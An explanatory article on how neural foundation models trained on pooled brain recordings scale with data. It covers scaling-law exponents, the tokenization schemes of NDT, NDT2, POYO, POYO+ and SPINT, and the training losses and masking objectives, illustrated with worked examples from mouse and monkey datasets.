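# How models of neural activity improve as they are trained on more recording sessions

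## Neural recordings, pooled training and scaling curves

A neural foundation model is a large artificial neural network that researchers train on brain recordings pooled from many animals or people, and then adapt to a new recording or task. Most are transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The approach also comes from language models, which improve in a fairly regular way as they are trained on more text. Models of brain activity might improve in the same way with more recordings. The pooled recordings now run to hundreds of hours and, in mice, to millions of neurons. Researchers do not yet agree on whether the improvement follows a regular law, how steep it is, or where it stops.

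Better models of neural activity could help paralysed people control a computer or a prosthetic arm. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) discusses a more ambitious goal, building "embodied digital twins", which are simulations of a brain and body that learn from recorded neural activity and behavior. The hope is that they would acquire human caution and cooperation along with human ability. The slope of the scaling curves helps estimate how much recording this would take. A large recording programme might be enough if the curve is steep, but if it is shallow, the twins may need more data than electrodes and microscopes could ever collect.

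### What electrodes and microscopes record

Neurons signal to one another with spikes, electrical pulses that last about a millisecond. An electrode near a neuron detects these pulses as small changes in voltage. In monkeys and people, researchers mostly use arrays, grids of fine needles that stay in the surface of the cortex. The main datasets in *Neural Latents Benchmark '21* (Pei, Ye et al., 2021), a standard test of models for such data, have between 54 and 182 neurons each. In mice, many laboratories use Neuropixels probes, thin silicon shanks with contacts along their length. These pass through several brain regions and record hundreds of neurons at once.

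A single contact usually picks up spikes from several neurons. Software therefore sorts the spikes by the shape and position of their waveforms and assigns each group to one presumed neuron. Some laboratories skip the sorting and treat all the spikes on one channel as if they came from a single neuron. "Unit" can refer to either a sorted group or an unsorted channel.

In calcium imaging, researchers fill neurons with a substance, usually a protein that the cells themselves produce, whose fluorescence rises when a neuron fires, and they film the tissue through a microscope. This method covers far more cells than electrodes do. In *OmniMouse*, Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues (2026) pooled 323 recordings from the visual cortex of 73 mice, with 2.3 million neurons in all, or about 7,000 per recording. Imaging is slower, though. Their microscopes captured only 6 to 14 samples a second, and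 the fluorescence lags behind the spikes. According to measurements in *SpikeSSL* (2026), the signal from one isolated spike takes about 0.10 seconds to rise and 0.18 seconds to decay with the common indicator GCaMP6s, and about 0.02 and 0.08 seconds with the newer GCaMP8 variants. Spikes that fall close together merge into one bump, and an algorithm has to estimate how many there were. An hour of imaging therefore holds different information from an hour of electrode recording, even for the same number of neurons.

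### Why each session has its own neurons

A session is one continuous recording from one animal or person. Two sessions almost never contain the same set of neurons. A mouse brain has tens of millions of neurons, and none has an exact counterpart in another mouse. Even within one animal, a new probe insertion lands in slightly different tissue. A permanently implanted array moves a little relative to the cells around it, so some units drop out of the recording and others appear. A microscope can return to roughly the same patch of cortex, but experimenters often choose a new patch or depth to sample more cells.

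The problem can arise even within a session. Andre, Mahato and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark *BrainWideBench* on Neuropixels recordings from 139 mice. They first tried training models on the early part of each session and testing them on the late part. For tasks that involved predicting the activity of particular neurons, this was so hard that the scores barely separated good models from bad ones. They suspect that neuron identity becomes unreliable over long periods, as probes shift and activity drifts. For those tasks, they switched to interleaved five-minute blocks.

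The word "river" is the same token in every document, so what a language model learns about it from one book applies to the next. Unit numbers in a neural recording are only labels, and unit 17 may be a different neuron in the next session. A simple decoder that estimates the horizontal and vertical velocity of a monkey's hand from 130 neurons has 260 weights, two for each neuron. If the next session has 142 neurons in an unrelated order, those weights are useless.

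For this reason, researchers long fitted a separate model to each session. Each model was trained from scratch on perhaps an hour of data, and sometimes much less. For example, one benchmark session from Pei and colleagues contains 15 minutes of reaching. Each model also had to relearn anything that held across animals, such as the typical course of activity before a movement.

### Pretraining and tests on new animals

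Pooled training has two stages. In pretraining, researchers train one network on many sessions, using some method to handle the different neurons recorded in each. In fine-tuning, they continue training on a small amount of data from the target session. The benefit of pretraining is the difference in performance between this model and a from-scratch model, which has the same architecture but is trained only on the target session.

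How much a given performance gap means depends on what the researchers held out of pretraining. The easiest test uses held-out trials, which are new moments from sessions in the training pool. Held-out sessions are harder because their neurons are new, though the pool may include other sessions from the same animal. When researchers hold out whole animals, the pool contains no data from those animals.

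Andre and colleagues use this last kind of test, pretraining on 126 mice and evaluating on 13 others. For decoding behavior, a model may use the first 40% of a new mouse's trials for fine-tuning and the next 20% for validation before being tested on the remaining 40%. A good score therefore shows that the model adapts quickly to a new mouse, but not that it could work without data from that mouse. Willeke and colleagues instead base their data-scaling curves on held-out data from seven mice that were in every training set, so the curves show how much recordings from other mice improve predictions for mice already in the training set.

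### The scores and the noise ceiling

Researchers usually score models that decode behavior by R², which is one minus the ratio of the model's squared error to the total variance of the quantity it predicts. R² is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that always guesses the average. Pei and colleagues decoded a monkey's hand velocity from one session in which it reached through a virtual maze. They obtained an R² of 0.62 by smoothing the spikes and fitting a linear decoder, and 0.91 when they first used a deep network to remove noise from the activity.

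The common score for predictions of spikes themselves is bits per spike. The model gives an expected firing rate for each neuron in each short time bin. The Poisson distribution, a formula for random counts, then gives the probability of the observed spikes under those rates. The score is the base-2 logarithm of that probability minus the same quantity for a baseline that always predicts each neuron's average rate, with the difference divided by the number of spikes. A score of zero means the model does as well as the baseline, and a negative score means it does worse.

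The size of such a score is hard to judge. Williams (2026), in *Bits per Spike as a Betting Game*, proposes converting the underlying likelihood gain into the recording time needed, on average, to reject the baseline at the 5% level. His examples are neurons in the mouse thalamus that fire according to the direction of the head. The most strongly tuned cell needs about 120 milliseconds of new data and a middling one about 11 seconds, while roughly 15 minutes of test data were not enough for a weakly tuned cell. The model had the same form each time, so the spread comes from the neurons. Pei and colleagues likewise warn against comparing bits per spike across datasets, whose neurons differ in number and firing rate. They also found that smoothing the output of one network improved its decoding of hand velocity but worsened its prediction of spikes. A scaling curve could therefore rise on one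 score and stay flat on another.

Studies of visual cortex tend to use single-trial correlation, the correlation between a neuron's predicted and recorded activity on individual trials. Its weakness is that even an ideal model cannot reach 1, because a neuron responds differently each time a mouse sees the same film clip, and a model that receives only the film cannot predict the difference. The noise ceiling is the best score any model could reach with the inputs it has.

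The fraction of explainable variance explained, or FEVE, corrects for this. Experimenters repeat some stimuli many times, measure how much the responses vary between repeats, and subtract that noise variance from both the model's error and the total:

FEVE = 1 − (model's mean squared error − noise variance) / (total variance − noise variance)

Suppose a neuron's responses have a total variance of 10, of which 6 is variation between repeats. A model with a mean squared error of 7 has an R² of only 0.3, but its FEVE is 1 − (7 − 6)/(10 − 6) = 0.75. A model that perfectly predicted the stimulus-driven part of the responses would have a FEVE of 1, an R² of 0.4 and a single-trial correlation of about 0.63.

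The ceiling also depends on the model's inputs. Some of the variation between repeats reflects whether the mouse is running or alert, and the activity of neighbouring neurons partly reflects this too. A model with access to those signals can predict part of what FEVE would count as noise. The choice of evaluation can also limit scores. In *SpikeProphecy* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting spikes, 28% of neurons fire more regularly than a Poisson process would. Their average correlation stays near 0.07 whichever model makes the forecast, while deep models reach about 0.5 overall. More training data of the same kind may barely improve forecasts for those neurons.

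### Scaling laws

A scaling curve plots performance or error against the amount of data, the number of parameters or the computation used, usually on logarithmic axes. The best-known examples come from language models. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They measured the loss, which is low when a model assigns high probability to the token that comes next. The loss followed a power law, with each doubling of the data multiplying it by roughly 0.94. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

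Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted a fuller formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss on new text.
- N is the number of parameters, and D the number of training tokens.
- E is the floor, the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
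- A/N^α is the extra loss due to the model's limited size. A sets how large this term is, and the exponent α how fast it shrinks as the model grows.
- B/D^β is the extra loss due to limited data, with B and β in the same roles.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Gopher, an earlier language model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, these values give a size term of about 0.05 and a data term of about 0.25. Doubling the parameters would lower the loss by about 0.01 and doubling the data would lower it by about 0.04, so Gopher was limited more by its data than by its size. They confirmed this by training Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, on more than four times as much text with the same computing budget. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. Willeke and colleagues conclude that current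 models of mouse visual cortex are data-limited, meaning that they improve with more data but no longer with more parameters.

The exponent β matters most in deciding how much to record. Halving the data term requires multiplying D by 2^(1/β), which is about 10 if β is 0.3 and about 1,000 if β is 0.1. Starting from 100 hours of recordings, the first halving would require a total of about 1,000 hours if β is 0.3 and about 100,000 hours if β is 0.1. A second halving would raise those totals to about 10,000 hours and 100 million hours. Recording 100 million hours from one animal at a time would take more than 11,000 years of continuous recording.

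Small errors in β therefore have large consequences, and β is hard to measure. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of Hoffmann's data points from a published graph and fitted the same formula again. They found a β of 0.37 and traced the discrepancy mainly to an optimizer that had stopped too early. With the corrected β, each halving takes less than seven times as much data, rather than about twelve times. Their estimate of the floor E was also higher, at 1.82, which is connected to the change in β because a higher assumed floor leaves less loss to remove, and that loss then seems to shrink faster. The formula of Kaplan and colleagues has no floor, so their data exponent of 0.095 describes the whole loss and is not comparable with β. For neural data the floor corresponds to the noise ceiling, which researchers often do not know. They also have far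 fewer points to fit. For example, the data-scaling curves of Willeke and colleagues use five dataset sizes.

Extrapolating a fitted curve is also risky. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that Hoffmann's formula fits the data used to derive it well, but its predictions for larger training runs get worse the further those runs are from that data. A fitted curve also applies only to one training method. If parameters and data multiply at a steady rate, the formula implies that gains shrink each year. Yet in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Either the methods improved or the inputs grew faster than before. Likewise, a shallow curve for today's models of neural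 activity doesn't prove that better methods would need as much data.

Brain recordings fit the formula awkwardly in two more ways. Hoffmann and colleagues had so much text that they trained their models on most of it only once, whereas neuroscientists have to reuse their recordings. *DIVER-1* (2025), a study of models for electrical recordings from inside the human skull, cites evidence that repeated data is almost as useful as new data for about four passes, after which the returns drop sharply. It is also unclear what D should count. Researchers report hours, sessions, animals, neural tokens (the pieces of activity that a model takes as single inputs, whose size varies between models) or neuron-hours (one neuron recorded for one hour). The recordings behind *BrainWideBench* amount to over 800,000 neuron-hours. Recording the same mice for twice as long, recording twice as many neurons at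 a time, or recording twice as many mice would each double that figure, but there is no reason to expect the same gain from each.

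## How one model takes in recordings of different neurons

Each session has its own set of neurons, so a transformer can train on many sessions only if they are all converted to a common format. A transformer's input is a list of tokens. Every token is a vector of the same length, but the list can be as long as the computer's memory allows. The model's designer has to choose which piece of the recording becomes a token and how the token identifies the neuron or neurons it came from.

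The choices are easier to compare on a toy recording that lasts one second and has 100 channels, each counted as one unit. Each unit fires 10 times, which gives 1,000 spikes in all. That rate is realistic, since the ten public datasets that D'Agostino, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) compiled in *Evaluating Neural Data Tokenizers* have median firing rates from about 4 to about 38 spikes a second per neuron. In bins of 20 milliseconds, the toy recording becomes a grid of 50 × 100 = 5,000 spike counts. If the spikes fall at random, about four in five counts are zero.

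Inside a transformer, tokens exchange information through attention, which Ye and Pandarinath (2021), in *Representation learning for neural population activity with Neural Data Transformers*, describe step by step. A layer multiplies each token by three learned matrices to obtain a query q, a key k and a value v. The new version of token i is a weighted sum of all the values:

y_i = Σ_j w_ij v_j, where w_ij = exp(q_i · k_j) / Σ_l exp(q_i · k_l)

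The weight w_ij is large when the query of token i matches the key of token j, and the weights for each i add up to 1. When all the tokens attend to one another (self-attention), a list of M tokens requires M² dot products, so doubling the list quadruples that number. Each output is a weighted sum, and the order of the terms doesn't affect a sum, so shuffling the tokens only shuffles the outputs, unless the tokens carry information about their positions. Shuffling the entries inside a token changes the result, because the learned matrices multiply each entry by different numbers.

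### One token per time step

The Neural Data Transformer (NDT) of Ye and Pandarinath makes one token from each time bin. They mostly used bins of 10 milliseconds and got similar results with bins of 2 to 20 milliseconds. With 20-millisecond bins, the toy recording gives 50 tokens, each a list of 100 spike counts. After the last layer, a linear readout turns each token back into 100 numbers, the logarithms of the estimated firing rates.

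NDT, like a simple linear decoder, identifies each neuron by its position in the list of channels, so reordering the channels gives neurons the wrong weights. Changing the number of neurons is worse. In the simplest version of NDT, the width of a token equals the number of channels, and the query, key and value matrices are square. The three matrices in a layer hold 30,000 weights for 100 channels and about 122,000 for the 202 neurons in the monkey recording that Ye and Pandarinath used, so neither set of weights fits the other recording. This didn't matter to them because they trained on one session at a time.

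Researchers can pool sessions by adding "stitching" layers. Each session gets its own read-in matrix, which converts its neurons' activity into a vector of standard width, and its own readout matrix, which converts the transformer's output back to that session's neurons. If the standard width is 128, the toy session needs 100 × 128 = 12,800 weights for each matrix, or 25,600 in all. A session with 130 neurons needs 33,280. The transformer between the two matrices always receives 128 numbers, so every session can use the same one.

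Stitching relies on the fact that the activity of neurons in a population tends to rise and fall together in a few dominant patterns, which can look similar from one session to the next even though the neurons differ. *Neural Data Transformer 2* (Ye, Collinger and colleagues, 2023) describes stitching as an attempt to extract this stable part of the activity. The model must learn both matrices from scratch for each new session, so the new channels can come in any order, but the matrices stop working if the channels are reordered afterwards.

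The drawback is that thousands of new weights must be learned from very little data. Ye and colleagues point out that clinical recordings may contain only dozens of trials, so the matrices can easily fit noise. Some earlier projects used movements that subjects repeated in the same way in every session to give the matrices a good starting point. This isn't possible when the animal reaches freely from one random target to the next.

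Many groups that work with implanted arrays avoid the problem by skipping spike sorting. An array with 100 channels then provides 100 spike counts every day, and the 17th always comes from the same electrode, although the cells near that electrode may change. This works only within one animal or person.

### Patches of channels

NDT applies attention across time but relates neurons to one another through fixed weights. A model could instead treat every channel in every bin as its own token, but the toy recording would then have 5,000 tokens, and each layer would need 25 million dot products. Ye and colleagues judged that this would take too much computation. As a compromise, their second model, NDT2, divides the channels into patches, much as image models divide a picture into small squares of pixels.

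With 32 channels per patch, the 100 channels fill three patches and leave 4 channels for a fourth, which NDT2 pads with 28 empty places. Each 20-millisecond bin gives 4 tokens, so the toy recording gives 200. With 16 channels per patch, it would give 7 tokens per bin and 350 in total. Ye and colleagues based the patch size on the memory of their graphics processors, which could handle about 2,000 tokens. They wanted windows of up to 2.5 seconds, or 125 bins, which leaves room for 16 patches per bin.

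NDT2 has no neuron-specific weights. To build a token, it projects each count in the patch to a short vector, using the same weights in every session, and joins these vectors end to end. It also receives learned tokens for the session, the subject and the task. A new session with a subject and task seen in training therefore starts with only one new vector, the session token. Ye and colleagues then fine-tune the whole network on the new session, which requires only neural data, before they train a decoder for behavior.

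A model that groups channels into patches still depends on their order. A channel's position in its patch determines which entries of the token its count fills, so moving it from position 3 to position 20 makes the network treat its activity as another neuron's. A single session token would have to encode how all 100 neurons differ from those in earlier sessions. In practice, much of the adjustment to new neurons happens during fine-tuning.

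### One token per spike

Azabou, Arora and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified, Scalable Framework for Neural Population Decoding*, dropped the grid of counts. Their model, POYO, treats every spike as a token made up of the spike's time and a unit embedding, which is a learned vector of 128 numbers for the unit that fired. A lookup table holds one embedding per unit, which all of that unit's spikes share. The toy recording gives 1,000 spike tokens.

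A silent unit would produce no tokens, so the model could not distinguish it from a unit that was never recorded. POYO therefore adds two tokens per unit to mark the start and end of the window, which brings the total to 1,200. *Leveraging unlabelled data for generalizable neural population decoding* (2026) keeps the spike tokens but replaces these markers with one set of unit tokens in the middle of each shorter chunk of time.

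POYO has no bins, so it represents time by rotating the queries and keys before comparing them. Each pair of entries in a vector is rotated by an angle of 2πt/T, where t is the token's time and T is a period that ranges from 1 millisecond to 4 seconds across the pairs. For a pair with a period of 100 milliseconds, the rotations for two spikes 25 milliseconds apart always differ by a quarter turn, wherever the spikes fall in the window. The dot product between them therefore reflects the interval between the spikes and not their absolute times. An NDT with 20-millisecond bins could not distinguish a spike at 1 millisecond from one at 19.

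The list of spikes can be long, so POYO first compresses it using a fixed set of learned vectors called latents, up to 512 in the experiments of Azabou and colleagues. In cross-attention, the latents supply the queries and the spike tokens supply the keys and values, so each latent collects a weighted sum over the whole recording. For the toy recording, this takes 1,200 × 512, or about 614,000 dot products. The later layers apply self-attention to the latents alone, which takes about 262,000 dot products per layer. With 24 such layers, the total including cross-attention is about 6.9 million, compared with 34.6 million if all 24 layers worked on the original 1,200 tokens. The reduction is greater for recordings with more tokens. Some of their training windows contained 20,000 tokens, and a single layer of ordinary self-attention on those would take 400 million dot products.

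POYO also uses cross-attention to produce its outputs, with each output query collecting information from the latents. To decode hand velocity 100 times a second, the model uses 100 queries per second, each with its own time. Because the times can be spaced differently for each recording, POYO can train on data from laboratories that sampled behavior at different rates. The queries also contain a session embedding, a learned vector that can absorb differences in equipment and procedure.

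For a new session, Azabou and colleagues can freeze the whole network and learn only the new rows of the lookup table and one session embedding, or 100 × 128 + 128 = 12,928 numbers in the toy case. They call this unit identification. It requires a sample of recorded behavior from the new session, because training adjusts the embeddings to reduce the error in decoded velocity. They can then fine-tune the rest of the network as well.

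The order of the channels no longer matters, because each spike carries its unit's embedding and attention gives the same result whatever order the spikes are listed in. The labels must still be correct, because if a file swaps the labels of units 17 and 42, each unit's spikes get the other's embedding and the model misinterprets both.

A test by Azabou and colleagues bears on whether the embeddings describe the neurons or are arbitrary codes. They took two sessions that the model had already trained on, replaced the embeddings with random vectors and ran unit identification again. In one session, all 73 relearned embeddings had the unit's original embedding as their nearest neighbour. In the other, about 97% of 116 did. The procedure is evidently reliable, and data from a unit largely determine its embedding once the network is fixed. But because the network had trained on those same units,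 the test doesn't establish that a neuron in a new animal would get an embedding close to those of neurons with similar functions.

A model that predicts neural activity also has to produce a separate output for each neuron. *POCO* (2025), a forecasting model that adapts POYO's encoder, uses each unit embedding both as a label for the neuron's input and as a query that extracts how the population influences that neuron.

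### Tokens for calcium imaging

Calcium imaging records a fluorescence value for each neuron in each frame, rather than discrete spikes. *Multi-Session, Multi-Task Neural Decoding from Distinct Cell-Types and Brain Regions* (Azabou, Pan and colleagues, 2025) adapts POYO to such data as POYO+. The model creates a token for each neuron in each frame by joining the neuron's learned embedding to a projection of its fluorescence value. Imaging the toy recording's 100 neurons at 30 frames a second would therefore produce 3,000 tokens per second.

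A silent neuron still produces 30 tokens a second, so the number of tokens depends on the frame rate and the number of neurons, not on how often they fire. The recordings that Willeke and colleagues pooled, with about 7,000 neurons at 6 to 14 samples a second, would produce 42,000 to 98,000 tokens a second. Compression therefore matters even more here than it does for spikes. In one analysis, POYO+ reduces each one-second window to 64 latents.

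The embedding table for POYO+ has a row for each of more than 100,000 neurons. The embeddings start with no information about brain region or cell type, so the model has to learn whatever they represent from the activity and the decoding tasks. Order and labels matter in the same way as in POYO. For a new session, Azabou, Pan and colleagues first train the new neuron and session embeddings, then the decoder and finally the encoder. They report that the model already converges when only the embeddings are trained.

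POYO+ also decodes several things at once. Its output queries combine the session embedding with a learned task embedding. For one second of a mouse watching moving stripes, the model can use 30 queries for running speed, 30 for pupil position, one for the stripes' orientation and one for their temporal frequency. A new task needs its own embedding and a small linear layer, but the latents and the rest of the decoder stay the same.

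### Inferring a neuron's identity from its activity

Adapting the models described so far to a new session requires training matrices, embeddings or the whole network, which is inconvenient for a paralysed person who wants to use a decoder every morning. *SPINT* (Le, Fang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the lookup table with a network that calculates each unit's identity from a short stretch of its activity.

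SPINT makes one token from each unit. With 20-millisecond bins the toy recording gives 100 tokens, each a list of 50 spike counts. The windows that Le and colleagues used range from 50 bins for a monkey's finger movements to 700 bins, or 14 seconds, for a person attempting to control a robotic arm. The model then works as follows:

1. The experimenter records a few calibration trials, without any information about the subject's movements or intentions.
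2. SPINT stretches or compresses the trials to a common length, passes each trial of a unit through a small network φ, averages the results over trials, and passes the average through a second network ψ. The result is the unit's identity vector, E_i = ψ(mean of φ(trial) over trials).
3. It adds this vector to the unit's current window of activity, Z_i = X_i + E_i.
4. Cross-attention collects information from all the Z_i, with one learned query for each behavioral variable, such as horizontal and vertical velocity. The output is the behavior at the last time step of the window.

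The networks φ and ψ are the same for all units and sessions. On a new day, SPINT only has to compute 100 identity vectors, and its weights stay the same.

Le and colleagues also prove that the order of the channels has no effect. If someone reorders the units in the same way in both the calibration data and the current window, the identity vectors and the sums Z_i change order to match. The attention weights then follow the same order as the values they multiply, so the weighted sum stays the same. The proof requires the calibration data and the current window to use the same order, because each unit must receive its own identity.

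They also tried two simpler designs. Fixed position vectors, which assign an identity to each channel number, did not carry over to new sessions. Leaving out identities made the model insensitive to the order of the units but discarded information about what each unit does. At each training step, they also removed a random share of the units, from none to nearly all, so that the decoder would not depend on a particular unit or population size.

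Unlabelled activity gives limited information about a neuron. For example, one neuron might fire for leftward movements and another equally strongly for rightward ones. If their responses are mirror images and the calibration trials contain both directions equally often, the two neurons' sets of trials look the same, so SPINT gives them the same identity vector even though a decoder must treat them in opposite ways. Real tasks and neurons are less symmetrical, and units that persist from one day to the next may have recognisable firing patterns, but those patterns help only within one subject. Le and colleagues trained a separate model for each dataset, each with one subject, and left transfer between subjects and tasks to future work. They also needed recorded behavior to train φ and ψ, though not to use them on a new day.

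### The cost of recording more neurons

The next table lists the number of tokens for one second of recording and the number of dot products in the first attention layer. The last two columns show the effect of increasing the number of neurons from 100 to 1,000 at the same firing rate. The NDT row assumes stitching with a fixed width, and the NDT2 row leaves out the three tokens for session, subject and task. POYO has 512 latents and POYO+ has 64. SPINT decodes two variables at 50 time points, with a separate pass for each.

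| Model | Tokens, 100 neurons | Dot products, 100 neurons | Tokens, 1,000 neurons | Dot products, 1,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDT | 50 | 2,500 | 50 | 2,500 |
| NDT2 | 200 | 40,000 | 1,600 | 2,560,000 |
| POYO | 1,200 | 614,400 | 12,000 | 6,144,000 |
| POYO+ | 3,000 | 192,000 | 30,000 | 1,920,000 |
| SPINT | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 |

In NDT, most of the computation added by extra neurons is in the stitching matrices, which grow in proportion to the number of neurons. Without stitching, ten times as many neurons would make the square matrices inside each layer a hundred times larger. NDT2 needs little computation when there are few patches, but the amount grows with the square of the number of patches. At 1,000 channels, a 2.5-second window would contain 4,000 tokens, twice as many as Ye and colleagues could process, and they expect that devices with thousands of channels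 will need a different way of handling space. In POYO, POYO+ and SPINT, computation in the first layer grows in proportion to the number of neurons. In the later layers of POYO and POYO+, it stays constant because the number of latents is fixed.

The same second of brain activity can thus count as 50 tokens or 1,200. For POYO, the count also depends on the firing rate. At 38 spikes a second instead of 10, the toy recording would give 4,000 tokens, with the same duration and number of neurons.

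The token count also doesn't measure how much useful information survives tokenization, which D'Agostino and colleagues call a "critical and underexplored" part of the design. Binned counts are still the most common format and single spikes are the main alternative. *Scaling Neural Motor Decoding via Decoupled Behavioral Pretraining* (2026) considers an encoder of each kind. Researchers usually train the tokenizer together with the rest of the model, which makes its contribution hard to isolate. D'Agostino and colleagues instead trained a range of tokenizers separately from the rest of the model, to compress and reconstruct spikes. Some reconstructed new recordings almost perfectly but produced vectors that were nearly useless for decoding behavior, while others with similar reconstruction produced highly informative vectors. They did not test the five models above against one another, but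 their result is a reason not to choose a format only because it preserves every spike.

### Parameters that grow with the data

In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for language models, the number of parameters N and the amount of data D are separate quantities, and an experimenter can double the text without changing the network. A language model's embedding table doesn't grow with the text because the vocabulary stays the same size, and Kaplan and colleagues left that table out of their parameter counts. With unit embeddings, every newly recorded neuron adds a row to the table, so adding recordings of new neurons also adds parameters.

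Parameters specific to each neuron or session can add substantially to a model's size. Azabou and colleagues trained one version of POYO on 100 sessions with 9,789 units, which requires a table of 1.25 million numbers. That is a third of the 3.8 million parameters they give for a six-layer network, and about a tenth of the 13 million for a 26-layer one. A later version was trained on 27,373 units, whose embeddings hold 3.5 million numbers. A table of the same width for the 2.3 million neurons in Willeke and colleagues' recordings would hold 294 million. With stitching, the read-in and readout matrices for 100 sessions like the toy recording would need 2.56 million weights, nearly as many as the roughly 3 million in NDT2's usual encoder.

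A model trained on 100 sessions has about 1.24 million more embedding parameters than a model of the same depth trained on one session, so comparing them varies the parameter count as well as the amount of data. The extra parameters arguably do not make the model bigger, because any single recording uses only its own 100 or so rows of the embedding table. The network does no more computation on that recording than before and has no more capacity to represent it. But the rows are still free parameters fitted to data, and they can fit noise. Reporting the shared parameters and the per-neuron parameters separately avoids the ambiguity. Parameters in models of visual cortex can be separated in the same way, since these models combine a shared core with a small readout for each neuron.

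The distinction also affects what more data can improve. The 100-session version of POYO was trained on 4,367 neuron-hours of recordings, an average of 27 minutes per unit. Another 100 sessions of the same kind would double the data for the shared layers, but each unit's embedding would still be fitted directly to only about 27 minutes of that unit's spikes. Recording every session for twice as long would add the same number of neuron-hours and also double the data for each embedding. NDT2 and SPINT have no per-unit embeddings, so their size stays fixed as neurons are added, but the shared network has to handle the differences between neurons by itself.

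## What the models are trained to predict and what carries over to new animals

The weights shared by all sessions can learn only what lowers the training loss. A network trained to reconstruct hidden spikes may therefore learn different things from the same mice than one trained to estimate paw speed, and adding more mice may help the two networks by different amounts. Researchers now often compare such networks on recordings from the International Brain Laboratory, a group of neuroscience laboratories that all run the same experiment.

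In the experiment, a striped patch appears on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turns a small wheel to bring it to the centre. The mouse gets a drop of water for a correct turn and hears a burst of noise after a wrong one. The contrast of the patch ranges from 100% down to zero, where the mouse has to guess. It can still guess better than chance in some blocks of trials, because the patch appears on one side 80% of the time. Neuropixels probes record the neurons while cameras film the whiskers, paws and tongue. The repeated-site dataset targets the same five brain regions in every mouse, and the Brainwide Map dataset covers 276 regions in 139 mice. The laboratories share equipment, protocols and spike-sorting software, which removes some of the usual differences between their recordings.

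### The losses

Most models that predict neural activity estimate an expected number of spikes, λ, for each neuron in each time bin. If the recorded count is n, the Poisson loss is

loss = λ − n ln λ + ln(n!)

This is the negative logarithm of the probability of n under a Poisson distribution with mean λ. Suppose the model predicts that a neuron will fire 10 times a second, so λ is 0.2 in a 20-millisecond bin. The loss is 0.2 if the bin is empty, 1.81 if it contains one spike and 4.11 if it contains two. Over many bins, the average loss is lowest when λ equals the neuron's true mean count μ. A small error δ in λ adds about δ²/(2μ) to the average loss, so the same error adds ten times as much for a neuron that averages 0.1 spikes per bin as for one that averages 1. With squared error, it would increase the loss equally for both, and busy neurons, whose counts vary most, would tend to dominate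 the training.

A network that received all the counts could lower this loss by copying its input. Masked prediction prevents this by hiding part of the recording, usually by setting its counts to zero, and training the network to reconstruct that part from the rest. NDT hides whole time bins across all neurons. In next-step prediction, the hidden part is at the end of the window, so the network predicts it from the past alone, as a language model does.

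These objectives require only neural activity, while supervised decoding also requires a record of behavior. For a continuous variable such as wheel speed, the usual loss is the squared error. For categories, such as a left or right turn, it is the cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct category. The loss is 0.11 if p is 0.9 and 0.69 if p is 0.5.

A model that decodes several variables is trained to minimise a weighted sum of their losses. In a short pilot run of POYO+, Andre and colleagues found that the network began to overfit the mouse's choice after about three passes through the data, while its predictions of continuous variables were still improving. Each trial contains one choice but 50 values of wheel speed for every second of movement. The researchers therefore gave choice a weight of 0.01, contrast 0.1, reward 0.5 and each of five continuous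 variables 1.

### Hiding neurons and regions as well as time

If all neurons disappear together for 20 milliseconds, a network can fill the gap from the same neurons' activity just before and after. It has little need to learn how neurons relate to one another. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a "universal translator" for neural dynamics at single-cell, single-spike resolution*, therefore introduced multi-task masking, or MtM. For each batch of training data, the program picks one of four masks at random:

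- Neuron masking hides random neurons, and the network reconstructs them from all the others.
- Causal masking hides future time bins.
- Intra-region masking hides some neurons in one brain region, and the network may use only the remaining neurons of that region.
- Inter-region masking hides neurons in one region, and the network may use only other regions.

A learned "prompt" token indicates which mask is in use. At test time, the experimenter supplies the token that best fits the task.

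Zhang and colleagues first trained the same NDT network on a single session with each mask separately. They scored it in bits per spike on four tests, one for each mask.

| Test | Time-bin mask (NDT) | Neuron mask | Causal mask | Intra-region mask | Inter-region mask | MtM, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron from all others | 0.84 | 1.04 | 0.44 | −9.86 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Future activity | 0.42 | −0.21 | 0.48 | −2.97 | 0.01 | 0.57 |
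| Neuron from same region | −0.20 | −0.22 | −0.36 | 0.32 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| Neuron from other regions | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.23 | −9.06 | 0.90 | 0.84 |

Each of the four new masks was the best single mask on its own test, but most did badly on at least one other. A network trained with only the intra-region mask predicted neurons from the whole population far worse than a baseline that always guesses the average rate. The mixture of masks did well on all four tests, although neuron masking and inter-region masking each did slightly better on their own tests.

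For the multi-session experiment, Zhang and colleagues pretrained on recordings from 34 mice and fine-tuned on five others, using stitching layers to connect each session to the network. Compared with training on the target session alone, pretraining with MtM raised the score for predicting future activity from 0.28 to 0.46 and the score for predicting each neuron from all the others from 1.00 to 1.11. Decoding improved less, with accuracy for the mouse's choice rising from 0.85 to 0.88 and R² for whisker movement from 0.67 to 0.68.

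The models were also pretrained on 10 mice, which gives a curve with three points. Between 10 and 34 sessions, every score except choice kept rising with MtM, but only the score for predicting future activity kept rising with NDT's time-bin masks. Both used the same network and mice, so the difference came from the training objective.

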